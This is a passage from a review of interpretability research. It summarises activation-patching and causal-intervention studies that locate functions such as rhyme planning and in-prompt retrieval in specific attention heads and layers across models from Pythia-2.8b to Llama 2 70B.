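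The shift in Gemma-3-27B depended on a few attention heads. Patching any one head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word had almost none. Patching five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter test, which followed the path from the last word through those heads to the line break, changed it 57% of the time, which is 90% of the best result from replacing the whole state. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but random sets of heads had no effect. Even a fairly large model can therefore localise a function in a few heads.

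### Retrieving information from a prompt

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested 18 models from four families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of their tasks require the model to find something in its prompt, such as the city where a story takes place. They copied the hidden state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt with a different story and question.

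Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story, and the second asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. When Variengien and Winsor copied the state at a middle layer from the first prompt to the second, the model answered "Paris". The state had therefore carried over the first prompt's question, which the model then applied to the second story. In Pythia-2.8b, copying the state before layer 13 left the answer unchanged. Copying it at layer 15 or 16 transferred the question, and copying it after layer 27 transferred the first prompt's answer.

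The effect appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. For questions about stories, it appeared in every model, in layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. This is the best evidence that a stage of processing keeps roughly the same relative position as models grow. But Variengien and Winsor included only tasks that a model solved with more than 70% accuracy, which left 106 of 270 combinations. Models with more than 6 billion parameters met this threshold on every task, while smaller models often met it only on the easier tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about how small models handle hard tasks.

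In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the patch worked best between layers 39 and 43 for every task, including a simple copying task that peaked earlier in the other models. This could mean that processing becomes more localised at large sizes. However, Falcon 40B, the model closest in size, did not show the same concentration, and Variengien and Winsor can't tell whether size or architecture is responsible.

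The components a model uses within a narrow range of layers can also vary between prompts. In Pythia-2.8b, only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer were the same from one prompt to another, on average. Some attention heads helped to retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. Variengien and Winsor examined individual components only in this model, so it is unclear whether larger models reuse components more often.

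### The largest causal tests

The largest model was Llama3-8B in the merging experiments on dictionary definitions and Gemma-2-9B in the swapping experiments on categories of nouns. Almeida and colleagues chose models of this size because their computing resources were limited, and they suggest testing models with 70 or 135 billion parameters next.

Causal tests on larger models have covered related subjects. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on visual concepts in Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters and recorded the layer at which each intervention worked best. These layers formed two clusters for particular things, were spread almost evenly over the network for visual styles, and were mostly late for abstract concepts. The patterns varied considerably between model families, and models may process a concept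 in a picture differently from a word's definition.

Dumas and colleagues' translation test, which used simple, drawable concepts, included Llama 2 70B. Bandarkar and colleagues used facts and switched off experts in a model with 106 billion parameters. Both studies show that interventions on meaning or knowledge can work in much larger models, but neither compared how widely a definition is spread at different sizes. That comparison would need several models from one family, the same definitions for all of them, and a curve for each model showing how much of the effect remains as the number of parts grows.
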